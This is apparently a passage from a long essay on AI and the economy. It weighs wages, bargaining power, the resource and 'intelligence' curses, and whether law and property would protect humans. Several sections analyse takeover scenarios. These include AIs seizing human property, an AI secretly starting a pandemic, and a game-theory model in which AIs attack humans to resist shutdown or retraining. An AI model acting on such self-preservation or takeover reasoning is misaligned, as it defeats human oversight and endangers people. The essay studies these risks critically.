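We can't tell from 2026 employment data which of these economists is right. People still do most paid work, so wages could rise in the next few years even if Korinek and Suh's worst scenario is coming. Job losses in a few occupations wouldn't prove the pessimists right either, because Restrepo expects some workers to lose while total wages rise. Early figures can hide a coming decline, as they did for horses. There were still 26 million of them in 1915, seven years after Ford began selling the Model T. But people have also concluded too soon that human workers were being replaced as horses were. The economist Wassily Leontief made the comparison in 1966,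 and he seemed to be right in 1982, when unemployment passed 10 percent after rising from one recession to the next. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* points out that the long rise ended there.

### Comparative advantage

Many people reply that comparative advantage will always leave work for humans. Suppose an AI can write 10 reports or answer 20 calls in an hour, while a person can write 1 report or answer 10 calls. The AI is better at both, but it gives up half a report for every call it answers, while the person gives up only a tenth of a report. Together they produce more if the person concentrates on calls, so it still makes sense to employ the person.

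This is correct, but it doesn't determine what the person earns. If the AI costs $20 an hour and answers 20 calls in that time, each call costs $1, and a person who answers 10 calls an hour can earn at most $10. If copying reduces the AI's cost to $0.50 an hour, each call costs 2.5 cents, and the person can earn at most 25 cents an hour, even though their comparative advantage hasn't changed. Barnett points out that anyone can find a job if they will work for almost nothing, and that comparative advantage doesn't rule out wages too low to buy food.

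Restrepo adds that the AIs would not leave the calls to people anyway. If calls were essential and only a fixed number of people answered them, that limit would hold back the whole economy as everything else grew. He compares AIs and people to a large country and a small one that trade with each other, where the large country ends up making both goods and its costs determine the prices.

Comparative advantage would be more reassuring if AI time stayed expensive. A shortage of chips or electricity could keep it expensive for years, and people would then have well-paid work that would cost too much to give to an AI.

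### Faster progress and human service

Rapid technical progress is a better reason for optimism, since it has outpaced population growth for two centuries. Korinek and Suh find that if machines also take over enough research, output and wages can both grow without limit, even after an earlier collapse. In their model, output and wages reach infinity in a finite time, which can't happen, and they expect fixed inputs to limit growth eventually. They don't have a model that includes both automated research and fixed inputs, so they can't say how long the boom would last. For somebody choosing a career in 2026, a 50-year boom would be as good as a permanent one.

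Wages could also stay high if customers insist on human workers. Cowen, in remarks quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, expects smart machines always to complement people. He describes a doctor whose job sounded to him more like being a therapist, friend and motivational coach. He thinks people made rich by machines would pay well for such personal service.

In the main example of Hanson's growth model, at least 25 percent of output initially goes to human labor. If that share fell to 5 percent, sustained by demand for services that only humans can provide, wages would at first fall to a fifth of their old level. They would then grow with the economy, which would double every 27 months. Wages would return to their old level in about five and a half years and then rise above it.

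This depends on rich customers spending a steady share of their growing incomes on human service. Restrepo thinks there is a limit to what they would pay. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a vastly better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. If enough computing power can make up for the missing touch, a human doctor can charge no more than that computing power costs. Bostrom similarly notes that people still keep horses for riding and racing, but might keep fewer if they could buy a cheap mechanical horse that ate hay and felt and smelled like the real thing.

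People sometimes prefer a human even when a machine is much better. They still watch human chess players, who would lose to a phone. But very few people make a living from chess, and a taste for human performers doesn't guarantee jobs for billions of people. These jobs also depend on human customers. If AI-run companies kept their profits and spent them on more hardware, as in Critch's Production Web, none of that money would go to therapists or chess players.

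### Laws that limit AI workers

Governments could reserve some work for people even after machines could do it. Korinek and Suh call such jobs "nostalgic" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough of these jobs, labor would remain scarce and wages could keep rising. They also simulate a government that wants wages to grow as fast as possible. It doesn't restrict automation for 14 years, then slows it down just before wages would have collapsed, and wages keep growing exponentially. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it loses almost all the output it could have had.

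Such a limit is a very expensive way to raise wages, and Hanson recommended taxing uploads instead and giving the money to people who would otherwise lose out. But a tax has some of the same problems. In his 1994 article, Hanson argued that without a world government or a strong international agreement, a ban on uploads would only delay them until another country developed them. Computers would keep improving in the meantime, so the eventual change would be more sudden and more unequal. A country that taxed AI workers heavily would similarly risk losing them to one that didn't.

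A singleton that cared about wages could impose the limit everywhere. In a multipolar world, governments would have to agree on it and catch cheats. Catching them would be easier because a few companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and hidden copies would be hard to run on a large scale without those companies' data centers. The agreement would have to last for as long as people wanted to live on their wages, and keeping it would cost more every year.

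## What bargaining power do people have when their labor is not needed?

Workers with low wages can still have considerable bargaining power. A wage depends on what an employer would lose if one worker left, but workers as a group can threaten to leave all at once. Conscripts earn very little, yet a government may fall within days if they all go home. So the third premise, that humans keep something the powerful need, could hold even if cheap AI workers made an hour of human labor nearly worthless. The premise fails if governments and firms can manage without human help.

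### What people can withhold

A strike works because the employer loses output until it ends, and it tends to fail when the employer has substitutes. In 1981, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them, while supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had stayed at work kept most flights going. AI could provide substitutes for nearly every job. Until it does, automation may give the remaining workers more bargaining power. If machines did everything in a port except operate the cranes, the crane operators could close it by striking, but their bargaining power would help hardly anyone else.

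Competition among employers helps strikers because they can take jobs at other firms. If AI does the work at every firm, the firms still compete for chips, electricity and customers, but none of them gains by hiring another firm's strikers.

Governments depend largely on taxes on what people earn and spend, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to pay. Drago and Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) reports that corporate taxes supplied only 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. If AI companies earned most of a country's income, its government would depend on their taxes and have to avoid upsetting them. Other governments would try to lure those companies away but would have little reason to compete for people. Drago and Laine expect countries to admit fewer immigrants, since countries let them in mainly for the work they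 do. That would make it harder for people to leave a badly run state, which Bostrom saw as one of the safeguards in a divided world.

Rulers also need soldiers and police who will obey. The killings in Beijing in 1989 show that *Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025), a book on AI and democracy, is too generous in claiming that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even under direct orders. One Chinese general refused to lead his troops against the protesters, but the leadership removed him and sent his army in under other officers. Still, rulers who can't tell how many soldiers will refuse have a reason to be careful, and armed drones that always obey would remove that reason. Military rivalry between states used to increase governments' need for recruits, but it needn't restore this leverage, because a race to build drones requires more factories instead.

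Fisher makes a similar argument about office staff, who can refuse an unethical order, tell the public about it or resign. Developers could build AI officials that also refuse illegal orders, perhaps more reliably than a frightened clerk would, but the public would then depend on whoever wrote the AI's instructions. A foreign rival might expose a government's abuses to embarrass it, without treating the rival's own people any better.

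People have leverage as customers only if their money comes from somewhere other than the company they buy from. A company can't get rich by giving people money to spend on its own products. If it gives someone $100, and they spend it on the company's goods that cost $40 to make, the company gets its $100 back but has lost the $40 it spent making the goods.

### What an agreement is worth

Suppose the owners of some machines and a group of workers can produce 100 together, and the workers can produce nothing alone. Each side's outside option is what it gets if they reach no agreement. Assume they split the gain from agreeing equally. If the owners can produce 10 without the workers, agreement adds 90, so the workers get 45 and the owners get 55. If better machines let the owners produce 98 alone, agreement adds only 2, so the workers get 1, even though they are as skilled as before and output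 with them is still 100.

Suppose two such owners want the same workers, and there are only enough workers for one of them. The owners bid against each other until hiring the workers is no better than doing without them, which happens when pay reaches 90 in the first case and 2 in the second. Competition doubles the workers' pay in both cases, but it can't raise pay above what the workers add. If there were more workers than the two owners wanted between them, the workers would have to compete with one another and would get almost nothing.

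Workers may also have something besides their labor. The table shows what they get in four cases, each with a single owner who can produce 98 alone.

| What the workers have | Owner gets without agreement | Workers get without agreement | Workers get with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their labor | 98 | 0 | 1 |
| Votes, which they use to tax the owner's output at 30 percent | 68.6 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
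| A fifth of the machines | 78.4 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| The ability to destroy 48 of the owner's output in a revolt | 50 | 0 | 25 |

Votes and property are worth far more than labor here, and the workers would get nearly all of that income without working. But they get the 29.4 from votes only if the government can make the owner pay, and the 19.6 from property only if somebody stops the owner from taking their machines. The threat of revolt instead helps the workers by making disagreement worse for the owner, and they don't have to carry it out as long as the owner believes them.

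The equal split is only an assumption. But when labor adds just 2, even a brilliant negotiator can't get more than 2 for it.

### Plagues and armies

Drago and Laine cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, which concludes that large falls in inequality have always followed total war, revolution, state collapse or a pandemic. The best-known of these pandemics, the Black Death, killed between a third and a half of England's people in 1348 and 1349. The resulting shortage of workers was almost the opposite of a situation in which AI makes their labor unnecessary.

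Historians have found from the accounts of estates, churches and colleges that by the middle of the fifteenth century, an English laborer's daily pay bought roughly twice as much as it had before the plague. Parliament ordered laborers in 1351 to accept their old pay, but employers who were short of workers kept outbidding one another.

Comparing wages before and after the plague can't prove that it caused the whole rise. Labor was also scarce in much of eastern Europe, but landlords there responded over the next few centuries by binding peasants to the land. English workers gained because employers needed them and couldn't stop them from leaving. If AI made labor abundant, the freedom to leave would give workers much less bargaining power.

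The link between armies and political rights is looser. Drago and Laine describe *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), in which McInnes and colleagues argue that states have to adopt whatever social structure keeps them competitive with other states. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors had bronze weapons, and they dominated both the battlefield and society. Iron later let states arm large numbers of foot soldiers. Power became less centralized and inequality fell.

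These examples were chosen to illustrate a theory, and counterexamples are easy to find. The Assyrian kings had large armies with iron weapons but shared very little power with their soldiers. Prussia conscripted its young men from 1814 but kept a voting system that favored the rich. The vote became equal there only in 1918, when the army was collapsing and the government feared revolution. Mass armies seem to give ordinary people leverage they can use mainly when the state is in trouble.

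### Why did elites share the vote?

European elites who gave poorer people the vote could expect to pay higher taxes as a result. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the elites did so because nobody would have believed their other promises. In the model, a rich minority governs, and the poor majority can occasionally organize a revolution, which always succeeds but destroys part of the economy. The rich can buy peace by paying the poor, but the poor know the payments will stop once the danger has passed. The vote makes the payments last, because the poor then set the taxes themselves.

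Suppose a poor person earns 10 a year, would get 12 a year permanently after a revolution, and gets 14 in any year when the rich pay as much as they can. If the poor can threaten revolution in only one year out of ten, accepting payments gives them 14 this year and an average of 10.4 a year afterwards. Unless they care little about the future, they do better to revolt while they can, so the rich have to offer them the vote, which gives them 14 every year. If the poor can threaten revolution in nine years out of ten, the payments bring their average income to 13.6, and the rich can prevent a revolution without giving up power.

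Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a nearly constant threat of revolution leads to welfare payments, while an occasional one leads to democracy. They use this to explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, created a welfare state without real democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

Their evidence comes mostly from the history of Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. When the British prime minister Earl Grey introduced electoral reform in 1831, he said his principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The reform of 1867 followed riots in London's Hyde Park and raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. British taxes grew from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900. In England and Wales the Gini coefficient,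 a measure of income inequality that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901.

If these figures are right, the threat of revolution can reduce inequality a great deal without any of the disasters in *The Great Leveler*. But Acemoglu and Robinson admit that the data on inequality are not very reliable, and the First World War must account for some of the rise in taxes by 1927. They reject explanations such as party rivalry and the spread of Enlightenment ideas as the main reason poor men got the vote. But British women gained the vote without posing a serious threat of revolution, which they think was mostly due to changing values. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later corrected the paper, and anyone who relies on the model's exact conditions should check the correction.

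If people are about to lose the power to strike or revolt, the model suggests that they should ask for lasting rights while they can still insist on them, rather than settle for a promise from AI owners to share their wealth later. But the model assumes that the rich can never take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson justify this by saying that it is hard to exclude people who have already formed political parties. Yet in 1850, new restrictions in France took the vote away from 2.8 million men who had only recently gained it, and Louis Napoleon seized power the next year. AI workers and soldiers would make it easier to take the vote away again.

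### What oil states suggest

Oil gives a government income that takes few workers to produce. Oil states are therefore a partial test of whether rulers answer to people whose taxes they don't need.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, examined data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and concluded that oil and mineral wealth tends to make states less democratic. He tested three explanations and found at least limited support for each: governments with oil can keep taxes low and hand out favors, so people make fewer demands on them; they can spend more on security forces; and growth based on oil may not bring the social and cultural changes that usually lead to democracy.

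In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) reached the opposite conclusion. They objected that countries with oil may differ from other countries in ways that researchers can't measure. If Saudi Arabia would have been an absolute monarchy anyway, comparing it with Denmark doesn't show the effect of oil. So they assembled records going back to 1800, tracked how each country changed as its resource income changed, and found no evidence of a resource curse.

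*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2012) re-examined this analysis, which covers such a long period that it could hide a recent change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries, and rulers could hardly stop depending on their taxpayers while most of the oil money went abroad. Many governments then took over the industry.

Other researchers also disagree about oil's effect on democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three standard measures of democracy. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbors. But Ross (2013), reviewing the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, sees robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian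 regimes last longer.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because oil could help dictators survive without making established democracies less democratic. Drago and Laine cite a study in which Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but states that were already fairly democratic did not. The evidence somewhat supports the worry about rulers who don't need taxpayers, but not the idea that every such government will turn on its people.

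### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine apply the resource-curse argument to AI. They say that states and companies look after people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting. Governments build schools partly because educated workers pay more tax, and technology companies offer free meals because they need programmers. If AI brought in the money instead, such spending would no longer pay for itself. Parents might still want human teachers, but nobody with power would have a financial reason to fund the schools. They call this loss of incentives the intelligence curse.

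Exceptional people would lose leverage too. Investors now have to bargain with brilliant founders and scientists because talent is rare, hard to recognize and often can't be bought. If AIs could do the same work, anyone with enough money could run copies of them. Drago and Laine expect that people who were already rich would then stay on top permanently, since nobody could rise through talent.

"The Intelligence Curse" argues that the curse from AI would probably be stronger than the one from oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need people in their armies and ministries. The essay expects the balance of power in AI to be fairly multipolar, but still warns that most people could lose control. It argues that competition makes matters worse, because a state that taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind the others.

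Their most useful evidence is a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had natural resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while a small group around the president kept the money.

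Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan, for example, came to power in 1970 in the middle of a rebellion. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from a ruler with advanced AI, who could detect nearly all plots and use drones against an uprising. A ruler could also withdraw the benefits once the danger had passed, as the rich do in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

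The comparison also counts against a simple version of the curse, because similar incomes led to very different results. And it shows that people can live comfortably with little control over their government, since Omanis got hospitals and schools while the sultan kept nearly absolute power.

The weakest part of Drago and Laine's argument is their conclusion that most people will be unable to support themselves because nobody powerful will profit from helping them. Rulers with no financial reason to help people may still do it if they care slightly and it costs little. In the earlier example of an economy that grew 63-fold, paying every human today's average income would take about 1.6 percent of output. A state that did this might hardly fall behind its rivals. But the recipients would have no way to insist on the payments, so this is a much better reason to expect people to live comfortably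 than to expect them to keep control.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Oil provides about 75 percent of state revenue in Saudi Arabia and about 30 percent in Norway. If rich countries came to rely on AI companies for a similar share of revenue, that would be a sign the curse was taking hold.

### Protection without a job

Pensioners and children do no paid work, but rich countries spend a great deal on both. This spending depends heavily on other people's labor. Payroll taxes fund American Social Security, for example, and workers support pensions partly because they have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. Children have parents who work and vote, and most children will eventually work too. If nobody's labor mattered, pensioners and children would no longer have relatives whose work gives them bargaining power.

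Rich countries generally also look after people with severe disabilities who will never work and have no family, though nobody profits from it. This is a harder case for the pessimists, and it shows that Drago and Laine are wrong to say that powerful institutions never care about people out of kindness. But kindness may need to be backed by leverage. The Nazi government began to kill disabled people in 1939. Hitler halted the main gassing program in August 1941, after protests from churches and families whose support he needed for the war. The killing continued less openly, so the protesters' leverage gave the victims only limited protection.

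Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and it has remained one. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. But most of the state's revenue still comes from elsewhere, and Norwegians staff its army and ministries.

Botswana is a better example than Norway for optimists. By Ross's figures, its exports of minerals other than fuel equaled 35 percent of its economy in the mid-1990s, while Norway's fuel exports equaled 13 percent. Botswana has held competitive elections since independence in 1966, and when the ruling party lost in 2024, it left office peacefully. A government can evidently get much of its income from minerals and still answer to voters. But Botswana's government also relies on human soldiers and officials, as every government so far has.

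The right to vote doesn't depend on having a job, so people could keep it after their labor lost its value. Having several powerful actors might help, because rival parties will court voters as long as elections decide who governs. But elections only decide this if the losers give up power. Today, a president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs the help of many soldiers and officials. If AIs did those jobs, the outcome would depend on whether they obeyed the president or the law.

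## Could people rely on property and law instead?

People may still own houses, pensions and shares even if nobody powerful needs their labor or cooperation. The last of the four premises is that the law would keep protecting this property after its owners could no longer defend it themselves.

Having many AIs might help people rely on property and law. A single AI that could decide everything alone wouldn't need property law, but several AIs that couldn't defeat one another would need some way to settle who owns which data center. If the same law covered humans, people would benefit from rules that the AIs maintained for their own reasons.

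### A country to retire in

Hanson made this case in 2009 in *Prefer Law to Values*. When he asked his students what kind of future robots they would want, most wanted weak ones that were short, stupid and easily killed. The experts he met at a workshop mostly accepted powerful robots, but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point.

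Hanson asks readers to imagine that they have to leave their country and choose another. People would want cheap goods, little crime and neighbors who valued their skills. Hardly anyone would look for a nation of sickly and stupid people, or choose one based on a survey of national values. So as long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson wants them to be law-abiding and as capable as possible, because such robots make the best trading partners.

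Hanson compares choosing robots, once they are vastly more capable than people, to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. If robots keep the peace with humans using the same law they use among themselves, he expects people's "retirement income" to buy them a "comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world.

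In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson compares this approach with that of the philosopher David Chalmers, who would ideally like proof that AI systems, and all the systems they go on to build, will always have benign values. He thinks it would be easier and safer for each older generation to pay the younger one to keep specific loyalties, and to enforce those contracts.

Someone who retires abroad can usually go home if the locals change the law, but humans would have nowhere else to go. So their security would depend heavily on Hanson's condition that robots use one law for everybody.

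### Why would AIs protect human property?

Barnett has argued in online discussions that AIs would have a reason to respect human property. AIs will want protection from theft by other AIs, and if they took everything humans owned, they would weaken rules they rely on themselves. He compares humans to people over 80, who could do little to stop everybody else from taking their savings. If that happened, younger people would wonder whether they would be next. AIs will get "old" too, when newer models make them obsolete, so an AI that plans ahead has some reason to defend owners who can no longer compete.

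He also thinks that AIs might easily defeat people but would have little reason to. People would be too weak to threaten them, and AIs could get rich by selling their own work, so they would have no more need to rob people than Jeff Bezos has to rob workers on the minimum wage.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay whose author came to partly agree with Hanson, starts from the idea that, at first glance, powerful creatures would take people's property if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, was greater than the value of anything people might produce with it. Barnett argues that theft also makes the thieves' own property less secure, which adds to the cost of stealing.

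Whether this added cost is enough to deter AIs depends on how much people own. Suppose that seizing all human property would reduce the value of the AIs' own property by 2 percent, and ignore the cost of fighting and anything that people would produce. If humans own 90 percent of the world's wealth, the AIs gain that 90 percent and lose only 0.2 percent of the world's wealth. If humans own 1 percent, the AIs gain 1 percent and lose almost 2, so seizure leaves them worse off. Under these assumptions, human property is safe only when humans own less than about 2 percent of the world's wealth. Barnett's argument is therefore weakest in the period when AIs are already strong enough to take human property and people still own most of the world.

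Law also deters only crimes that somebody can trace. One of Barnett's critics imagined an AI that could expect to double its wealth if the people it did business with fell ill and died. It could secretly start a pandemic, with a 40 percent chance of getting caught. Barnett replied that people rarely try such strategies because they usually fail, since societies have evolved to punish them. That is largely true of human societies, where the police are about as clever as the criminals. If AIs were much cleverer than people, people would have to rely on other AIs to find the culprit and to care about the human victims.

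### The city run by mice

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would apply one law to everybody. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, they point out that people who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that he is a thief. AIs could likewise take human property without making other AIs distrust them. Humans never respected the property of dodos, and until fairly recently they often didn't respect the property of people from other cultures.

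Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine a city whose laws put ordinary mice in charge. The mice make the big decisions by running across a board with the options written on it. They also own most of the property, and the human residents have to use it for the mice's benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with nearly all the real power. They can't say when the change would come or what government would follow, but they think the arrangement clearly would not last.

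Barnett's argument suggests that whether AIs would defend human property depends on how they would see an attack on it. The human residents can rob the mice without worrying about their own property, because none of them will ever become a mouse. AIs, however, do have to worry about becoming obsolete. They have a reason to oppose the attack if they would see it as aimed at owners who can no longer compete, but if they would see it as aimed only at humans, they can join in and still feel safe.

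History suggests that governments can easily single out one group's property and leave other owners secure. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed England's monasteries and took their land. He sold much of it to gentlemen and merchants, who evidently still thought land was safe enough to buy. In 1887, the US Congress passed a law to divide tribal land into private plots. By 1934, Native American holdings had fallen from 138 million acres to 48 million, while American courts went on protecting other people's property. The holdings shrank partly because the government sold land it declared "surplus" and partly because many people sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes.

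Human property might be harder to separate from AI property than the monks' land was from everyone else's. If a company had human shareholders, borrowed from AI-run banks and bought its parts from AI-run suppliers, seizing the humans' shares could disrupt business for the company, the banks and the suppliers. People might therefore be safer investing in the same companies as AIs than keeping a separate human economy that AIs could take over entirely. But a list of shareholders would also show AIs exactly which shares belonged to humans, making them easier to seize.

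### Giving property rights to AIs

AIs would have a stronger interest in property law if they could own something. Today they can't. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that this makes conflict more likely. They consider AIs of roughly human ability whose goals partly differ from ours. The company that owns such an AI has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, since an AI that shares 40 percent of its owner's goals is worth much less than one that shares 80 percent. Either step would leave the AI achieving little or nothing of what it wants, so it has good reason to resist. If it does, the police and courts will take the company's side, so the AI's best plan may be to disempower humans altogether.

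Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. Attacks by humans include shutting down or retraining the AIs. The payoffs are invented, and only their ranking matters at this stage.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore the humans** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

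If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. The AIs therefore do better by attacking in either case, and the same is true of humans. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both held back.

The threat of punishment doesn't deter an AI that already expects its owner to shut it down, because it has nothing more to lose. Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted, while still making them work for their owners. In their example, AIs with this right get 1,500 if they obey and humans get 3,500, and neither side gains by changing course. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such bargain is possible. The AIs need more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting,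 and the humans need more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone, which adds up to more than 3,999. Humans would also be tempted to cancel the right later, because anything it gives the AIs is taken from humans.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs have the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. An AI could develop a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked, and both sides would gain. Property rights would let it keep what it earned. The right to sue would stop people from extorting good terms by threatening to damage it. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it.

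A contract not to attack would be worthless because nobody would be around to enforce it after an attack, as Salib explains in episode 44 of Daniel Filan's podcast. Courts can enforce small contracts, however, such as one to deliver computing power. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and trading can continue indefinitely unless somebody attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking.

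There is some evidence that trade promotes peace among humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Salib and Goldstein also cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But the people in these studies could expect to remain useful to one another, so we can't infer from them what happens when one side stops needing the other.

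### How long would the trade have to last?

The total of 5,001 gives distant trades the same weight as the next one. Salib and Goldstein say that if the two sides cared less about the future, they would in general need more trades. This is wrong if each side discounts later trades by a constant percentage, because the total then has an upper limit. If each trade counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. To beat the 5,000 from attacking, the discount has to be below 0.06 percent per trade. If the two sides trade every day, that is about 20 percent a year, which is easy to meet. If they trade once a year, hardly anybody is patient enough. So peace depends on how much a year of trade is worth compared with what an attacker could seize, and on how long both sides expect the trade to continue.

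Trade also doesn't remove the danger of a war that neither side wants. If the AIs expect humans to attack, they still get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting. Suppose peaceful trade would eventually earn each side 6,000. On these payoffs, a side should keep the peace only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If trade would earn each side 10,000, less trust is needed, but that likelihood must still be above about 17 percent.

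The model probably overstates the advantage of trade in another way, because its payoff from trade continues forever while its payoff from attacking is fixed at 5,000. An AI that seized the world's factories could keep running them. In a multipolar world, it could also keep trading with the other AIs, so it would lose only what trade with humans had added.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if humans run out of things to offer. People can sell land and other resources only once, so in the long run their labor has to stay valuable, and that depends on what AIs are short of. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that is better than people at everything and wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of chips, it may pay people to look after its servers, because people can live without chips and the AI would rather use its own on primes. If it is short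 of energy, it will do the work itself, because it needs less energy than a person does. It then has a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and, as they put it, "let humans starve in the dark".

This makes their proposal a poor fallback, because the law works only while people have something the powerful need, and people were supposed to rely on it when they no longer did. Hanson's and Barnett's arguments are more useful as fallbacks because they don't require human labor to be worth anything.

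In an online discussion of the proposal, one of the pair compared humans to South Korea, which grew rich by trading with much richer economies. Even if AIs owned almost everything, a small share of a vast total could make people very wealthy. A commenter objected that companies will produce AI workers on demand, as they produce goods, so humans would not keep any advantage for long. South Korea didn't have that problem because its customers could not build new workers whenever Korean ones became too expensive.

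Having many AIs does not strengthen the proposal either. The game treats them as a single player, which Salib and Goldstein think may be accurate for the first AGI, since copies with identical goals could act as one. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to copy themselves freely, because a fast-growing AI population could upset the balance. They would also deny AIs the rights to improve themselves and to keep secrets. Competing countries would find these limits hard to maintain, for much the same reasons that they would find it hard to tax AI workers.

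### Living on investments

Even if the law holds, people need enough property to live on. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect wages to collapse, possibly below subsistence, while most people become vastly better off. People would live from investments, rent and government payments instead. Trillions of AI workers and robots would produce so much that even a small retirement portfolio would probably be enough for a comfortable life. (The three run Mechanize, a company that wants to bring this future about as soon as possible, so they have an interest in making it sound pleasant.)

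Barnett and colleagues compare future humans to the citizens of Qatar, who make up about 6 percent of its workforce, while migrants make up the rest. Citizens can retire at 50, with a minimum pension of over $5,700 a month. They also calculate that if American output and tax revenue rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

Barnett and colleagues concede that people who own almost nothing could be left destitute and might even starve. But they think this risk is small in rich democracies, where governments have increased social spending from less than 10 percent of output in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent now. They argue that the rich would have stopped this increase long ago if they could have.

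This is good evidence that the rich don't always get their way, but voters won those programs while governments still needed their labor, taxes and military service. Also, only about one person in six lives in a high-income country, and a garment worker in Bangladesh who loses her job to a machine can't vote to tax its owners in California.

The comparison with Qatar is also not very reassuring. Its citizens are safe among so many migrants partly because the government can deport anyone who causes trouble, and humans might not be able to do that to AIs. Qatari citizens also live very well but have limited influence over the state, which is ruled by a hereditary emir.

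### Losing ownership without theft

People could also lose most of their share of the world's wealth without anyone breaking the law. Suppose that AIs can own property, and that humans start with 90 percent of all wealth and AIs with 10 percent. All wealth earns the same return, but the share of their wealth that humans spend each year is 3 percentage points higher than the share AIs spend. The ratio of human to AI wealth starts at nine to one and shrinks by about 3 percent a year.

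| Years | Humans' share of wealth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 50 | 67% |
| 73 | 50% |
| 100 | 31% |
| 200 | 2% |

The result would be the same if both sides saved equally but the AIs earned 3 percentage points more on their investments. People would not have to become poorer for this to happen. If their wealth grew by 5 percent a year, they would be more than 100 times richer after a century.

People could keep their share by saving as much as the AIs did. As Christiano's example suggested, this would be easiest for people so rich that they needed very little of their income. Humans would also keep their 90 percent if a government taxed AI-owned wealth at 2.7 percent a year and people saved the proceeds. At 1 percent, their share would still fall, but only to a third. Either tax would require a government that could make AIs pay.

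The same arithmetic applies among humans, even if the law never lets an AI own anything. Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that he was probably wrong about the past. Machines needed workers, so when owners accumulated more machines, each machine became less profitable and wages rose. Once machines can replace workers, this limit on inequality disappears, and people who start rich and keep saving could end up owning almost everything. Trammell and Patel think preventing this would probably take a steep tax on capital in every country, since owners could move their wealth out of a country that acted alone.

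This is consistent with the claim that small investors would live comfortably, since somebody with a modest pension fund could be far richer than today and still own a tiny share of the economy. But it does imply that the humans who own the capital could soon be a few thousand families.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, questions whether ownership would keep even those families in charge. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), he compares human owners to the landed aristocrats of the industrial revolution. The aristocrats began with most of the wealth, but people who understood the new industries gradually overtook them.

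The comparison is a fair warning, though the British aristocracy declined very slowly. Aristocrats still dominated cabinets about a century after the first cotton mills opened, and some of their descendants are rich today. Human owners might have less time, because AI could change the economy much faster. They would also depend more on their managers. A duke who suspected his steward of cheating could hire another man to check the accounts and understand what he found. An owner who can't understand what an AI is doing with a company can only ask another AI. If that AI is intent-aligned, this may work very well, and ownership would then bring real control. If it isn't, the owner is in the same position as the ten-year-old heiress.

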